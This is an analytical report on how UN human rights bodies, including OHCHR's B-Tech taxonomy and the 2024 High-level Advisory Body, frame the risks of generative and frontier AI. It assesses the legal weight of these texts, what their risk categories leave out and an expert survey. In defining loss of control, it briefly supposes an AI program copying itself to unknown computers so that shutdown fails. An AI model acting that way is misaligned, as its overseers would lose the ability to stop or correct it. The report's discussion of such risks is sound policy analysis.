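# How UN human rights bodies have framed risks from generative and frontier AI

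## The UN bodies, their powers and the question at issue

Since 2023, several parts of the United Nations have published warnings about artificial intelligence, many of them framed in terms of human rights. The UN's human rights office listed ways that chatbots, image generators and similar systems can harm people's rights. Governments passed resolutions on digital technology. An expert group convened by the Secretary-General sorted the risks of AI by who or what is vulnerable to them. In September 2026, the High Commissioner for Human Rights told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity.

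Diplomats and lawyers designed human rights law mostly for cases in which a government wrongs identifiable people, such as when police torture a prisoner or a ministry closes a newspaper. An engineered pandemic or a computer system that its operators can no longer control does not fit that model well. Rights language might still make such dangers clearer, because it specifies duties and who owes them. Using it might also weaken the warning, if a danger to everyone ends up as one item in a long list of social concerns.

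### Who speaks on human rights at the UN

The law textbook *International Human Rights* (Alston, 2024) describes two kinds of UN human rights bodies. Some are based on the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, and can examine the conduct of any member state. Others are based on a particular human rights treaty and deal only with the states that have joined it.

The Human Rights Council derives its authority from the UN Charter. Its founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), provides for 47 member states, which the Assembly elects by secret ballot for three-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. The members are governments, represented by diplomats. They can debate any human rights subject, commission reports, review the record of every UN member in turn and make recommendations, but they cannot order a state, let alone a company,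 to do anything. In Alston's view, political considerations are almost always uppermost in the diplomats' minds, so it is sensible to read a Council text on AI as a record of what enough governments could accept in negotiation.

The High Commissioner is a single official whom the Secretary-General appoints, with the General Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The Assembly set these terms in *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), a resolution it adopted in December 1993. The resolution gives the High Commissioner modest powers: to promote and protect rights, make recommendations, coordinate UN work, advise states that ask for advice, and "engage in a dialogue with all Governments". Because the mandate covers all the rights of all people, the High Commissioner can already speak about human extinction, but has no power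 to halt the training of a dangerous AI model.

OHCHR, the Office of the High Commissioner, is the part of the UN Secretariat that supports the High Commissioner. It is also the Council's secretariat and carries out most of the Council's decisions, so the two are easy to confuse. Formally, the High Commissioner answers to the General Assembly. In 2010 Cuba and allied states proposed that the High Commissioner answer to the Council first, but the High Commissioner and most states resisted. A report that OHCHR presents to the Council therefore contains the office's own analysis, which the Council's 47 member governments may not share.

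The Council also gives mandates to independent experts, called special procedures, many of whom hold the title of Special Rapporteur. Each follows one country or one theme, and some take up individual cases or problematic laws, according to *What are the key differences between the UN bodies*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a non-governmental organisation. These experts can be blunter than diplomats, but their work is, in Alston's words, "almost entirely advisory".

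Alston counts ten treaty bodies. The important one for AI catastrophe is the Human Rights Committee, which is easily confused with the Human Rights Council. Its 18 members monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that protects rights including life, privacy and free expression. The states that joined the Covenant elect the members, who serve as individuals rather than as delegates. They work part-time, and the UN pays their expenses and a token fee of one dollar a year.

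The Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity. Its final report was *Governing AI for Humanity*. The Advisory Body belongs to neither family, because no treaty established it and the Human Rights Council did not appoint it. It also had no role in supervising compliance with human rights law. It is separate from the Council's own Advisory Committee, which is also made up of experts. Human rights was one of several fields of expertise in the group, alongside public policy, science and anthropology. Its members wrote about rights as advisers on AI governance who thought rights were relevant, which matters when their categories differ from OHCHR's.

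### What each kind of text weighs

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. By 2024 the Covenant had 174 parties, including the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the two countries whose companies build most of the strongest AI models have different obligations under the Covenant, however the Committee interprets it.

A general comment is a committee's published reading of its treaty, addressed to all the treaty's parties. The Covenant's drafters could not agree on what such comments were for, so Article 40 simply allows the Committee to send states "such general comments as it may consider appropriate". The early comments, from 1981 on, were short and cautious. The Committee worked on General Comment 36, on the right to life, from 2015 to 2018. It has more than 15,000 words and 281 footnotes, and Alston records that 23 states and 108 civil society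 groups made submissions on it.

There is some dispute over how much that effort counts in law. The International Law Commission, the UN's own body of international lawyers, takes a guarded position in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018). What states later agree, or consistently do, counts in interpreting a treaty. A committee's pronouncement can prompt such an agreement or refer to one, but nobody may presume that a silent state has accepted the committee's reading. The International Court of Justice had gone further in the Diallo case of 2010, giving "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation while holding that it was not bound by it. Neuman (2018), who was a member of the Committee from 2011 to 2014, cites that judgment in *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights* to support his view that careful interpretation is the most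 valuable thing its members do. The Committee has called its views on individual complaints an "authoritative determination", but it used that phrase of findings in particular cases, and applying it to general comments would be hard to justify.

States do not always follow the Committee's interpretations, even serious ones. In 1984 the Committee wrote in General Comment 14 that the production, testing, possession and use of nuclear weapons should be prohibited and recognised as crimes against humanity, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

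Council resolutions carry less legal weight than treaties. According to ISHR's training material, they represent the position of the Council's members, or of a majority of them. General Assembly resolutions on human rights are not binding in themselves either, but they carry more political weight because every UN member has a vote in the Assembly.

Neither an OHCHR report nor a speech by the High Commissioner has legal force of its own, but either can cite law that is binding. For example, if OHCHR writes that governments must protect people's lives from foreseeable threats and cites the Covenant, states that have joined the Covenant owe that duty independently of the report. A recommendation to pause the sale of some technology, with no treaty cited, is advice, though it may be very good advice. It is therefore worth checking the legal basis of every strong statement in these documents.

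### Rights-holders, duty-bearers and companies

The Covenant gives rights to individuals (the "rights-holders") and requires states (the "duty-bearers") to honour them. In General Comment 31, of 2004, the Committee added that these duties fall on the state as a whole, including its courts and legislature, so a government cannot excuse a breach by blaming another branch. The Committee also held that every state party has a legal interest in whether the others comply. In principle, one state could therefore object that another was letting a dangerous AI developer operate unchecked. The Covenant contains a procedure for complaints between states, but no state has ever used it.

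Human rights lawyers usually divide a state's duties into three: to respect, to protect and to fulfil. A state respects a right by not violating it, so it breaks this duty if its army relies on a targeting program and kills civilians unlawfully. It protects a right by preventing other people and companies from violating it, for instance by regulating a laboratory that could release a pathogen. It fulfils a right by taking positive steps so that people can enjoy it, such as paying for hospitals and disease surveillance. The Covenant speaks of respecting and "ensuring" rights, and the Committee reads the duty to protect into the word "ensure". Private companies develop most of the world's strongest AI, so arguments about catastrophe depend mainly on the duty to protect. This duty is also the hardest to define, because a state can obviously stop its own soldiers from shooting, but how much supervision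 of a private developer's research it owes the public is open to argument.

Companies are not parties to human rights treaties. The main international standard for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. The Guiding Principles have three parts: the state's duty to protect people against abuse by businesses, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and access to a remedy for people whom a business has harmed. The word "responsibility" was chosen deliberately for companies, because the Guiding Principles create no new legal obligations. Under the Principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means identifying actual and potential harm to people from its activities, preventing or reducing it, tracking whether the measures work and reporting on the results. A company that cannot address everything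 at once should start with the most severe harms. Unless a national law makes due diligence compulsory, a company can be called a duty-bearer only in a weaker sense.

### Kinds of AI and kinds of risk

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code, such as a chatbot that drafts a letter. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 and stopped being one as stronger models appeared, but it remained generative AI. Most frontier models are generative, but the two labels bring different worries to mind. "Generative" describes a system's output and suggests problems such as fake images and leaked personal data, while "frontier" describes its capability and raises concerns about what someone could do with it, or what it could do by itself.

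Catastrophic risk is the possibility of death or destruction on a very large scale. An example would be a terrorist group using an AI model to design a pathogen that kills millions of people. Existential risk is the narrower possibility of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, for instance through a pathogen that leaves no survivors. Almost any existential disaster would be a catastrophe, but humanity has recovered from many catastrophes, so a text about "catastrophic" dangers does not necessarily address extinction.

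Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, a program might copy itself to computers its operators do not know about, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies. Loss of control is one way harm could occur, and that harm could be small or enormous.

The word "systemic" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Human rights officials generally mean that a problem is built into social structures. For example, a hiring program trained on decades of biased decisions that goes on rejecting women is part of systemic discrimination. Engineers and financial regulators generally mean that a failure spreads through connected systems, as when many banks misjudge a shock because they rely on the same faulty model, and all sell at once. The phrase "systemic risks of AI" can refer to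 either, so readers worried about cascading failures may be wrongly reassured by a passage about discrimination.

### Four questions for every document

OHCHR's own position is that the law is largely in place already. In July 2024 it presented to the Council a survey of what UN human rights bodies had done on digital technology. According to GCHRAGD's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024), a summary by a non-governmental organisation, OHCHR found that gaps in protection came from poor implementation and not from any lack of established obligations. That may well be right for surveillance or discrimination, which were among the survey's seven themes. Loss of control and engineered pandemics were not among them, at least as the summary lists them, so the finding cannot simply be carried over. Four questions help to see whether it holds for a given danger:

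1. Do the authors name the hazard?
2. Do they explain how the harm would come about, and how likely it is?
3. Do they identify who must act?
4. Do they state when development or use must stop?

Rights language clarifies a risk if it lets a reader answer these questions more fully or more exactly than a plain description of the danger would. It dilutes the risk if it makes the answers vaguer, as when "a pathogen that kills millions" becomes "adverse impacts on the right to health". The same page can be more exact about who owes what to whom and vaguer about the hazard itself. A document on another subject, such as biased welfare software, does not dilute catastrophic risks by leaving them out.

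Privacy shows how the questions apply to an everyday harm. Iverna McGowan, an OHCHR adviser on technology, uses it as her example in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The hazard is that developers train generative models on personal data scraped from the internet. This harms people because they do not know that anyone has collected their data and cannot consent to its use. McGowan does not estimate how often this happens, which is hardly a serious omission for such a widespread practice, though it would be for an event that has never occurred. She says states and companies must act, and invokes the Guiding Principles for the companies. She also says that societies must allow for prohibitions on technology "when sufficient guardrails are not in place". This gives a condition for stopping, which many official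 texts lack, but she does not define a sufficient guardrail or say who would decide that the guardrails had failed.

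## Harm to identifiable people: the human rights office's list of generative AI risks

The UN B-Tech Project's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, which McGowan's office had drawn up, lists privacy among other harms. B-Tech, short for Business and Human Rights in Technology, is the OHCHR project that applies the Guiding Principles to digital technology. OHCHR launched it in 2019, and it turned to generative AI in 2023.

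The taxonomy was published by 27 November 2023, when the UN B-Tech Project's announcement *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) listed it as one of three papers already out. According to the event notice for the Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit*, B-Tech was to present its papers in Geneva on 30 November. The latest press articles in the taxonomy's endnotes, from late 2023, are also consistent with that date. Readers have sometimes taken the taxonomy for a 2024 document. Copies circulated in May of that year, and a Fortune newsletter of 6 June, *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* (Lazzaro, 2024), called it a recent report.

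The taxonomy supplements the main paper of the three, which the UN B-Tech Project calls its foundational paper. B-Tech based that paper on six months of research and consultation, with support from BSR, Shift and the Global Network Initiative, three organisations that work with companies on human rights. According to B-Tech's summary, states should combine regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. Companies that build foundation models (large general models on which other firms build products) should carry out thorough human rights due diligence, because everyone further down the chain depends on their work. B-Tech also complained in the paper that most AI governance initiatives had left out the due diligence that international standards already expect of companies. The taxonomy provides the list of harms that companies need to begin this due diligence. The third paper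 describes what companies were already doing.

### Why B-Tech prefers rights to "safe"

The taxonomy is meant to show that the most significant harms of generative AI to people are "in fact impacts on internationally agreed human rights". If this means that a lawyer can describe any grave harm to people as an impact on some right, it is true but not very informative. A pandemic that kills millions, for example, affects the right to life of each person who dies. The claim is much stronger if it means that anyone who works through the rights one by one will find the gravest harms, and a set of examples cannot prove it. B-Tech started from the rights and looked for examples of each, so a grave harm that nobody thought of under any of the headings would be missing from the taxonomy.

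The UN B-Tech Project gives several reasons for using human rights to describe AI risks. It regards them as the only norms the world has agreed on for what a life of dignity requires. States already have duties to protect them and companies already have a responsibility to respect them, so nobody has to wait for a new treaty on AI. Rights also set a threshold, because an effect counts only if it touches a person's basic dignity. They give companies and regulators a ready-made list to check a system against, and institutions and social movements work to defend them. B-Tech also thinks rights are more specific, and closer to the experience of people at risk, than the usual words for AI systems, such as "safe", "fair", "responsible" or "ethical".

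B-Tech has a point about those adjectives. A company that calls its chatbot safe has told its customers very little, whereas people can check a claim to respect privacy against a legal text and decades of argument about its meaning. But people who study catastrophic risk rarely stop at the word "safe". They ask, for instance, whether a model would help a biology student with no laboratory experience grow a dangerous virus. That question is much narrower than whether the model affects the right to life. Rights identify the victim and who owes the victim something, while a technical description explains how the damage happens. B-Tech compares rights only with the adjectives, so its comparison favors rights more than it should.

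### Ten rights and the people behind them

B-Tech groups the harms under ten rights, following the order of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a 1948 General Assembly text that is not itself a treaty. The order therefore does not reflect severity, which the Guiding Principles use to set priorities. Each heading has a short summary, the relevant legal articles and examples with sources. Lazzaro counted more than 50 examples. The table gives one for each right, and the last three are as she reports them.

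| Right | One example | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | A chatbot's false information leads someone to act against their own well-being | Especially users in a mental health crisis |
| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | A model produces derogatory text that spreads false stereotypes | People with marginalised identities |
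| Privacy | Users type sensitive information into a chatbot without understanding how the developer will use it | The users |
| Property | A developer trains a model on protected works without consent | The authors of those works |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | A chatbot imitates human conversation and sways people who do not realise it is a machine | The users |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | Harassers use fabricated content to frighten a journalist into self-censorship | The journalist |
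| Taking part in public affairs | Deepfakes (convincing synthetic images or recordings of real people) spread falsehoods about politics | Voters |
| Work and gaining a living | An employer in a labour dispute replaces workers with generative AI | The workers |
| Rights of the child | Children use a chatbot as a substitute for learning, which may limit their development | The children |
| Culture, art and science | Generative AI disrupts creative professions | Artists and writers |

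The right-hand column is not in the original, but it is easy to fill in because nearly every example involves an affected person. B-Tech identifies harm by asking who is worse off and which of that person's rights the system has damaged, not whether the system is accurate or works as its designers intended. This approach comes from the Guiding Principles. Under their official commentary, companies should look for specific impacts on specific people in a specific setting.

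Assessing harm person by person can cover disasters, since each of a million victims of an engineered disease has a right to life. The difficulty is thinking of the disease in the first place. If assessors start by asking people already affected by a product what has gone wrong, they will hear about stolen pictures and lost jobs. They cannot interview the victims of an event that has not happened, or know who those victims would be.

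However, B-Tech also includes a harm that has no identifiable victims. Under freedom of expression, it warns that large amounts of inaccurate content could drown out reliable information and erode public trust in the news and in politics, affecting democratic government generally. This harms a community, even if no single reader of a false article suffers much. The same method could presumably have covered other dangers that affect everyone at once.

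The count of 50 also overstates how many separate dangers the list covers, because the same problems appear under more than one heading. B-Tech notes that a single use of generative AI can put several rights at risk. False information, for example, appears under physical harm (it may incite violence), privacy (it may ruin a reputation), opinion, expression and public affairs. This repetition is useful to a company's lawyers because each heading brings different duties.

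### What the method finds

The taxonomy is most useful for harms that a developer could easily overlook, such as sexual deepfakes. An image generator that produces the deepfake a user asked for would score well on a quality test, but the harm falls on a woman who never used the product and may not know it exists. B-Tech places such images under physical and psychological harm, together with synthetic child sexual abuse material, and adds that women and girls face the greater risk.

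Data workers are another group that tests of a finished model would miss. To teach a model which outputs are harmful, companies pay people to read or look at large amounts of material and label it. In the entries on the right to work, Lazzaro singles out the exploitative side of this work. The harm occurs before the product goes on sale, and a chatbot can behave perfectly even if its makers treated these workers badly. Assessors would find them only by asking about everyone involved, not just the customers.

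Generative AI models may also work badly for speakers of low-resource languages, for which little training text exists, and a good average score can hide this. The UN B-Tech Project argues that worse service for users from certain linguistic or cultural backgrounds may be a form of discrimination. It also lists the problem under freedom of expression, since people cannot express themselves with a tool that barely works in their language. This framing improves on the language of performance because it treats a gap in the training data as something a company may owe it to people to fix.

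Of the four questions, these entries cover what the hazard is, how it hurts someone and which company or state could act. They contain little about how likely the harm is, but that matters no more here than in McGowan's privacy example.

### Weapons, infrastructure and loss of control

The taxonomy has no entry for biological or chemical weapons, loss of control, or the failure of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The right to life is not one of the ten rights either. It appears under the first heading, in a quotation from Article 3 of the Universal Declaration, which also protects liberty and security of person. B-Tech's summary of that heading mentions bodily security, mental health and personal liberty, but not life. B-Tech also cites the Covenant's article on arbitrary detention there, but not Article 6, which protects life and on which the Human Rights Committee had published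 its long General Comment 36 five years earlier. The omission is odd even by B-Tech's own standard, because in September 2023 the project had called for rules under which risk assessments consider the full range of human rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights respecting governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

Some passages come close to mentioning weapons. Under the first heading, the UN B-Tech Project warns that people may deliberately use the output of generative models to threaten others' physical security, and that some of the safeguards against this are reportedly easy to get around. A recipe for nerve gas would fit that description. But the examples given are incitement to violence, sexual imagery, false information and human trafficking, so a reader who did not already have weapons in mind would not think of them.

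B-Tech's taxonomy lists cyberattacks under the right to property. B-Tech says generative AI may help criminals write more effective material for spam, phishing and data breaches, causing people to lose property or suffer damage to it. Most cybercrime does harm property, but an attack that shut down a hospital's computers would endanger patients, which matters far more than the cost of the equipment. A company that files cyberattacks under property will probably think about stolen money and data rather than danger to people. B-Tech also notes that generative AI gives more people access to programming power. That risk could easily extend to attacks on water or electricity systems, but the taxonomy has no entry for them.

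The largest-scale harm B-Tech describes comes from disinformation. False reports of terrorist attacks, coups or electoral fraud could destabilise whole societies and set off widespread or random violence. B-Tech explains that people would believe the report and panic or take revenge, and that others would die as a result. It does not indicate how likely this is or say at what point a company should withdraw a system that produces such reports. Still, it clearly describes a danger to a society, not just to one person, in ordinary rights language.

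B-Tech also looks at risks that it considers new to generative AI. In Lazzaro's account, these include its use in armed conflict and the possibility that someone could combine several models into a larger system that autonomously spreads huge quantities of disinformation. "Autonomously" here means that the system would send messages without a person approving each one. Loss of control would also mean that its operators could not readily stop it. Armed conflict threatens lives on a large scale, but it involves many different harms, and the mention of it does not specify which ones AI would make worse.

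Another entry is relevant to catastrophic risk, although B-Tech did not write it with that in mind. Under freedom of expression, B-Tech warns against overbroad moderation, such as a developer stopping users from making graphic images that they intend as art or satire. That concern is fair, but anyone deciding how much a model should refuse also needs to consider the dangers of refusing too little. The taxonomy leaves out mass-casualty dangers, which are among the strongest reasons to refuse.

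### The defence that the list covers the present

B-Tech can answer such complaints by pointing to its paper's stated scope. The paper does not try to list every risk, is largely concerned with harms that are "currently being observed or may soon be", and covers generative AI rather than AI in general. Given that scope, it would be unreasonable to fault a list from November 2023 for leaving out human extinction, a risk for which there was no observational evidence.

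The defence works less well for weapons and infrastructure. At the start of that month, 28 governments, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, warning of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models and naming biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern. B-Tech must have been close to finishing its papers by then, so it may have been too late to react, but the worry was already widely shared. B-Tech also included forecasts, such as the joined-up disinformation system and the warning that generative AI may supercharge state surveillance. It therefore needed a reason to leave out other forecasts that were at least as grave, and the phrase "may soon be" is not one.

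B-Tech says that other risks are still emerging and may in future be "some of the most serious threats to human rights" from generative AI. This caveat is sensible, but it poses a bigger problem for the bolder reading of the thesis, because a list that may omit some of the most serious threats cannot show that the most significant harms are the ones it contains. The taxonomy does make a good case for the weaker claim that the grave harms people had noticed by late 2023 were also harms to rights.

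B-Tech's list may leave out catastrophic risks partly because of the mood among human rights organisations. The digital rights group Access Now argues in *UN Global Digital Compact* that organisations worried about existential risk draw public attention to speculative dangers and away from the real harms of AI. At the UN's business and human rights forum, High Commissioner Volker Türk called the threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work "clear and present", according to GPS Daily's *UN rights chief warns over generative AI*. All four are on B-Tech's list. But he also said that AI without safeguards could become a modern Frankenstein's monster, so his office did not avoid talk of runaway technology. Nothing in the taxonomy indicates that B-Tech left out catastrophic risks on principle. Its remit was the conduct of companies, and it may just have collected the harms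 that companies and campaigners were already bringing to it.

### A health clause from the wrong treaty

One of the legal citations under the first heading is wrong. The UN B-Tech Project attributes a right to "the best attainable state of physical and mental health" to Article 16 of the Covenant, but the Covenant has no such clause. Its Article 16 concerns "Recognition as a Person Before the Law", according to the title of the chapter *Article 16* (2020) in a Cambridge University Press commentary. The quoted words come from the first paragraph of Article 16 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the African Court reproduces on its website. Someone seems to have confused the two articles.

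None of the examples depends on this small error, but it does change who has a legal obligation. The African Charter binds only African states. The main global guarantee of the right to health is in the Covenant's sister treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has signed but never ratified. A reader of the taxonomy would conclude that the United States, as a party to the Covenant, has accepted a treaty duty to protect health against harm from AI companies. It has accepted no such duty under either of the treaties that do contain a right to health. The difference would matter in an engineered pandemic, because health is one of the first rights a lawyer would invoke.

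### How others have used the list

Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024) describes a summit where companies, governments, academics, investors and campaigners discussed how to put the papers into practice, including how to decide which risks of a generative AI product to deal with first. BSR later wrote a longer study, *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, which it planned to base partly on its work with B-Tech, including the taxonomy. The study connects potential harms to the different companies along the value chain and proposes what each could do about them. McGowan told UNRIC that various people working to implement the European Union's AI Act have used the taxonomy, but she did not say who they were or how they used it.

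Lazzaro concluded from the list, in Fortune, that generative AI will not commit these violations by itself, but powerful people who put profit and dominance first will. That is a fair conclusion from the examples, since in nearly all of them a person misuses a system or a company builds or sells it carelessly. It is less convincing as a conclusion about the technology, because B-Tech did not list loss of control, the one hazard in which the system's own behaviour would be the immediate problem.

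The most ambitious early use of the taxonomy is Roehrl (2024), *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business*, a policy brief for a UN forum on science and technology. Roehrl, who dates the taxonomy to November 2023, proposes that future AI governance prioritize B-Tech's ten rights, and that companies identify, prevent and mitigate the taxonomy's risk examples first. But B-Tech had offered the list as incomplete, and a company that followed this advice strictly could spend its whole budget on the 50 examples and never test whether its model helps people make weapons.

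Roehrl acknowledges that the harms of AI are still changing and that new ones will emerge. The brief proposes adding procedural rights to the ten, modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives the public access to information, a say in decisions and access to the courts in environmental matters. Roehrl would like a similar convention for AI and other large digital projects. This could help with some catastrophic risks. If people had a right to see what a developer knew about a model's dangers before its release, outside scientists could look for hazards that nobody has listed. Disclosure would be harder for other risks, because it would be unsafe to publish details of how a model helps to make a pathogen. Roehrl notes that the Aarhus Convention lets officials refuse disclosure on certain grounds, which they must apply narrowly. An AI convention would need a similar, carefully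 drafted exception.

It is unclear whether OHCHR has revised the taxonomy. In 2023 the UN B-Tech Project said that reactions to the papers would inform its work in 2024, so changes were possible. McGowan did not mention a new edition to UNRIC, but a short interview for the general public is an unlikely place to announce one.

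## Vulnerability: how the 2024 High-level Advisory Body sorted AI risks

B-Tech's taxonomy could cover only harms that someone had thought to write down. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI tried to avoid that limitation in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, by sorting risks according to who or what could be hurt instead of drawing up a definitive list. A UN press release of 19 September 2024, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, presented the report as a blueprint for addressing AI's risks and sharing its benefits.

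The text is a "majority consensus" of the 39 members, none of whom had to endorse it in full. This arrangement was probably necessary because the members had such different worries. They included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the group; Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has funded research on human extinction; and Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for exposing racist and sexist material in AI training data. They could agree to mention extinction, but they probably did not agree on how seriously to take it.

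The group had published a first version, the United Nations' *Interim Report* (2023), the previous December. It argued that AI already falls under existing norms, including the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the laws of war. The group then held 18 expert meetings with more than 500 participants, read over 250 written submissions and commissioned a survey. The final report contains seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund for countries that cannot afford the computing power AI requires.

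### Asking who is at risk

The Advisory Body calls trying to list every AI risk for all time "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and its uses change quickly. It prefers to sort risks by who or what is vulnerable. A phrase like "risk to safety" describes what might go wrong, but a government also needs to know who would suffer, where, and who should be held accountable. The Advisory Body thinks its approach would draw attention to those questions, and that the categories would stay useful when new dangers appeared.

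The advisory body's table of risks has four headings. "Individuals" covers risks to dignity, physical and mental integrity, life opportunities such as jobs and housing, and other human rights. "Politics and society" covers discrimination against groups and risks to national security, elections, trust in institutions, and values and norms. "Economy" includes dependence on other people's technology and risks to the stability of banks and infrastructure. "Environment" has a single entry, on the excessive use of energy, water and materials.

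The approach works well for children, whom the Advisory Body uses as its example. Starting from children leads it to propose that AI systems undergo child impact assessments, that nobody use children as subjects for AI experiments, and that children have a right to disengage from addictive products. Someone working from a list of technical faults might miss the last proposal, because an addictive product need not be faulty.

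The Advisory Body only partly refused to make lists. The table is a list, the survey had 14 categories of harm, and the Advisory Body wanted a future UN office on AI to prepare "a global governance risk taxonomy". This is consistent with refusing to make a list for all time, since a provisional list can be revised. But the choice of entries still matters, so the table deserves the same scrutiny as B-Tech's.

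### Mass-casualty weapons, runaway systems and concentrated power

The table includes weapons of mass destruction, but a reader could easily miss them. "Interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems" is the last of eight examples under individuals' physical and mental integrity, after loneliness, self-driving cars and access to health care. "Interaction" is so vague that it could mean software in a nuclear command centre or a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas, and different people would have to prevent each of these. Terrorism appears separately, under national security, in the same entry as border control.

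The Advisory Body's list of risks has no entry for loss of control. The nearest phrase, "loss of human autonomy", is in the entry on dignity, next to manipulation and surveillance, and seems to mean that people lose the ability to make their own choices. The Advisory Body knew about the problem, because it writes elsewhere that nobody understands AI well enough to control its outputs fully. I suspect the omission is partly due to its method.

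An expert would say that everyone is vulnerable to a system that nobody can stop, but the table has no row for risks that affect everyone.

The same difficulty appears in the survey, which asked experts which people or systems they feared for most. Of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. At least two answers fell under the keyword "everyone", which is too broad to be much help to a policy meant to protect particular groups.

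The Advisory Body could fairly reply that a risk to everyone rarely affects everyone equally. An engineered pandemic would threaten all countries, but it would kill more people where hospitals are scarce, and a government that knew this could send vaccines there first. Identifying who is most vulnerable therefore remains informative for most catastrophes, but not for extinction, where no group would be better off than another.

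The Advisory Body gives more attention to concentrated power, which it lists first under "economy" and returns to several times. It warns that a few developers and their host countries could impose the effects of AI on people who had no say. The "economy" heading is a little narrow, though. A competition authority can deal with a company that overcharges its customers, but a government that used AI to make itself impossible to vote out would be more of a political danger than an economic one.

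The Advisory Body mentions extinction only as an opinion it heard during its consultations. A footnote links to a one-sentence 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority. The Advisory Body says it does not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future is more likely, and that it concentrated on near-term risks. That is a legitimate choice of scope, but it is not evidence of how large the long-term risk is.

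### A model that helps attack a power grid

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to find flaws in the software that controls a regional power grid and to write code that exploits them. The power fails in midwinter and stays off for a week. B-Tech would probably have filed this under property, with other cyberattacks. It belongs in at least four places in the Advisory Body's table. The right-hand column below, added for this report, shows who would likely take charge of each part.

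| Entry in the table | What the attack does | Who would probably respond |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: health and safety | Patients lose life support and homes lose heating | Hospitals and the health ministry |
| Politics and society: national security | A terrorist group disables a region | Police and intelligence services |
| Politics and society: trust in institutions | People lose faith in officials who cannot restore the power | The government and emergency services |
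| Economy: critical infrastructure | Control systems fail, and water pumps and banks stop with them | The grid operator and the energy regulator |

The table's four entries help with preparation. A health ministry thinking about AI will usually consider faulty diagnoses, and the table gives it a reason to check hospitals' generators too. It also gives planners a reason to find out which towns have no backup supply and which patients depend on electricity at home.

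It helps much less with prevention, because none of the four entries identifies the company that built the model. That company could have tested whether the model finds flaws in industrial software, trained it to refuse such requests, or limited who could use it. In its chapter on global governance, the Advisory Body writes that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. But the table does not connect that observation to any particular risk and has no column for who is accountable, although accountability was one of the main reasons for sorting risks this way.

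Splitting one attack into four entries also hides how the damage spreads. When the electricity fails, the water pumps stop, and hospitals lose both power and water. This is "systemic" in the engineers' sense, and each ministry could prepare for its own part while no one prepares for the combined failure. The table also doesn't show how large each risk is, so an attack on a grid looks no more urgent than "fake friends", an example it lists under changes in human relationships.

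A government could fix most of this by keeping the four headings and adding, for each serious hazard, how it would happen, who could stop it earliest, and what test result should delay a release. But adding these details would require the technical analysis of causes that the vulnerability approach was supposed to move away from.

### What the Pulse Check measured

The survey, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The Secretary-General's technology office conducted it at the Advisory Body's request, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. They rated, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the following 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. The results for the 14 areas were:

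| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
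| Human rights violations | 61% |
| Use by companies that harms customers or users | 61% |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% |
| Environmental harm | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% |
| Harm to labour | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

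The Advisory Body states the first six percentages in its text. The other eight are sums of two segments in its chart, so rounding may have shifted them by a point.

The United Nations' *Final Report* web page describes the survey as the most comprehensive global scan of AI risks to date. That may be true of its geographical reach, but the sample was not random. The technology office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, including participants in the expert meetings, and added others whom early respondents recommended. The annex does not give the number of invitations, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. Half the respondents were nationals of Western countries, and 21 per cent were Americans, compared with 4 per cent from China. The survey results show what one well-connected group of experts worried about in May 2024, but are a poor basis for claims about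 AI experts in general.

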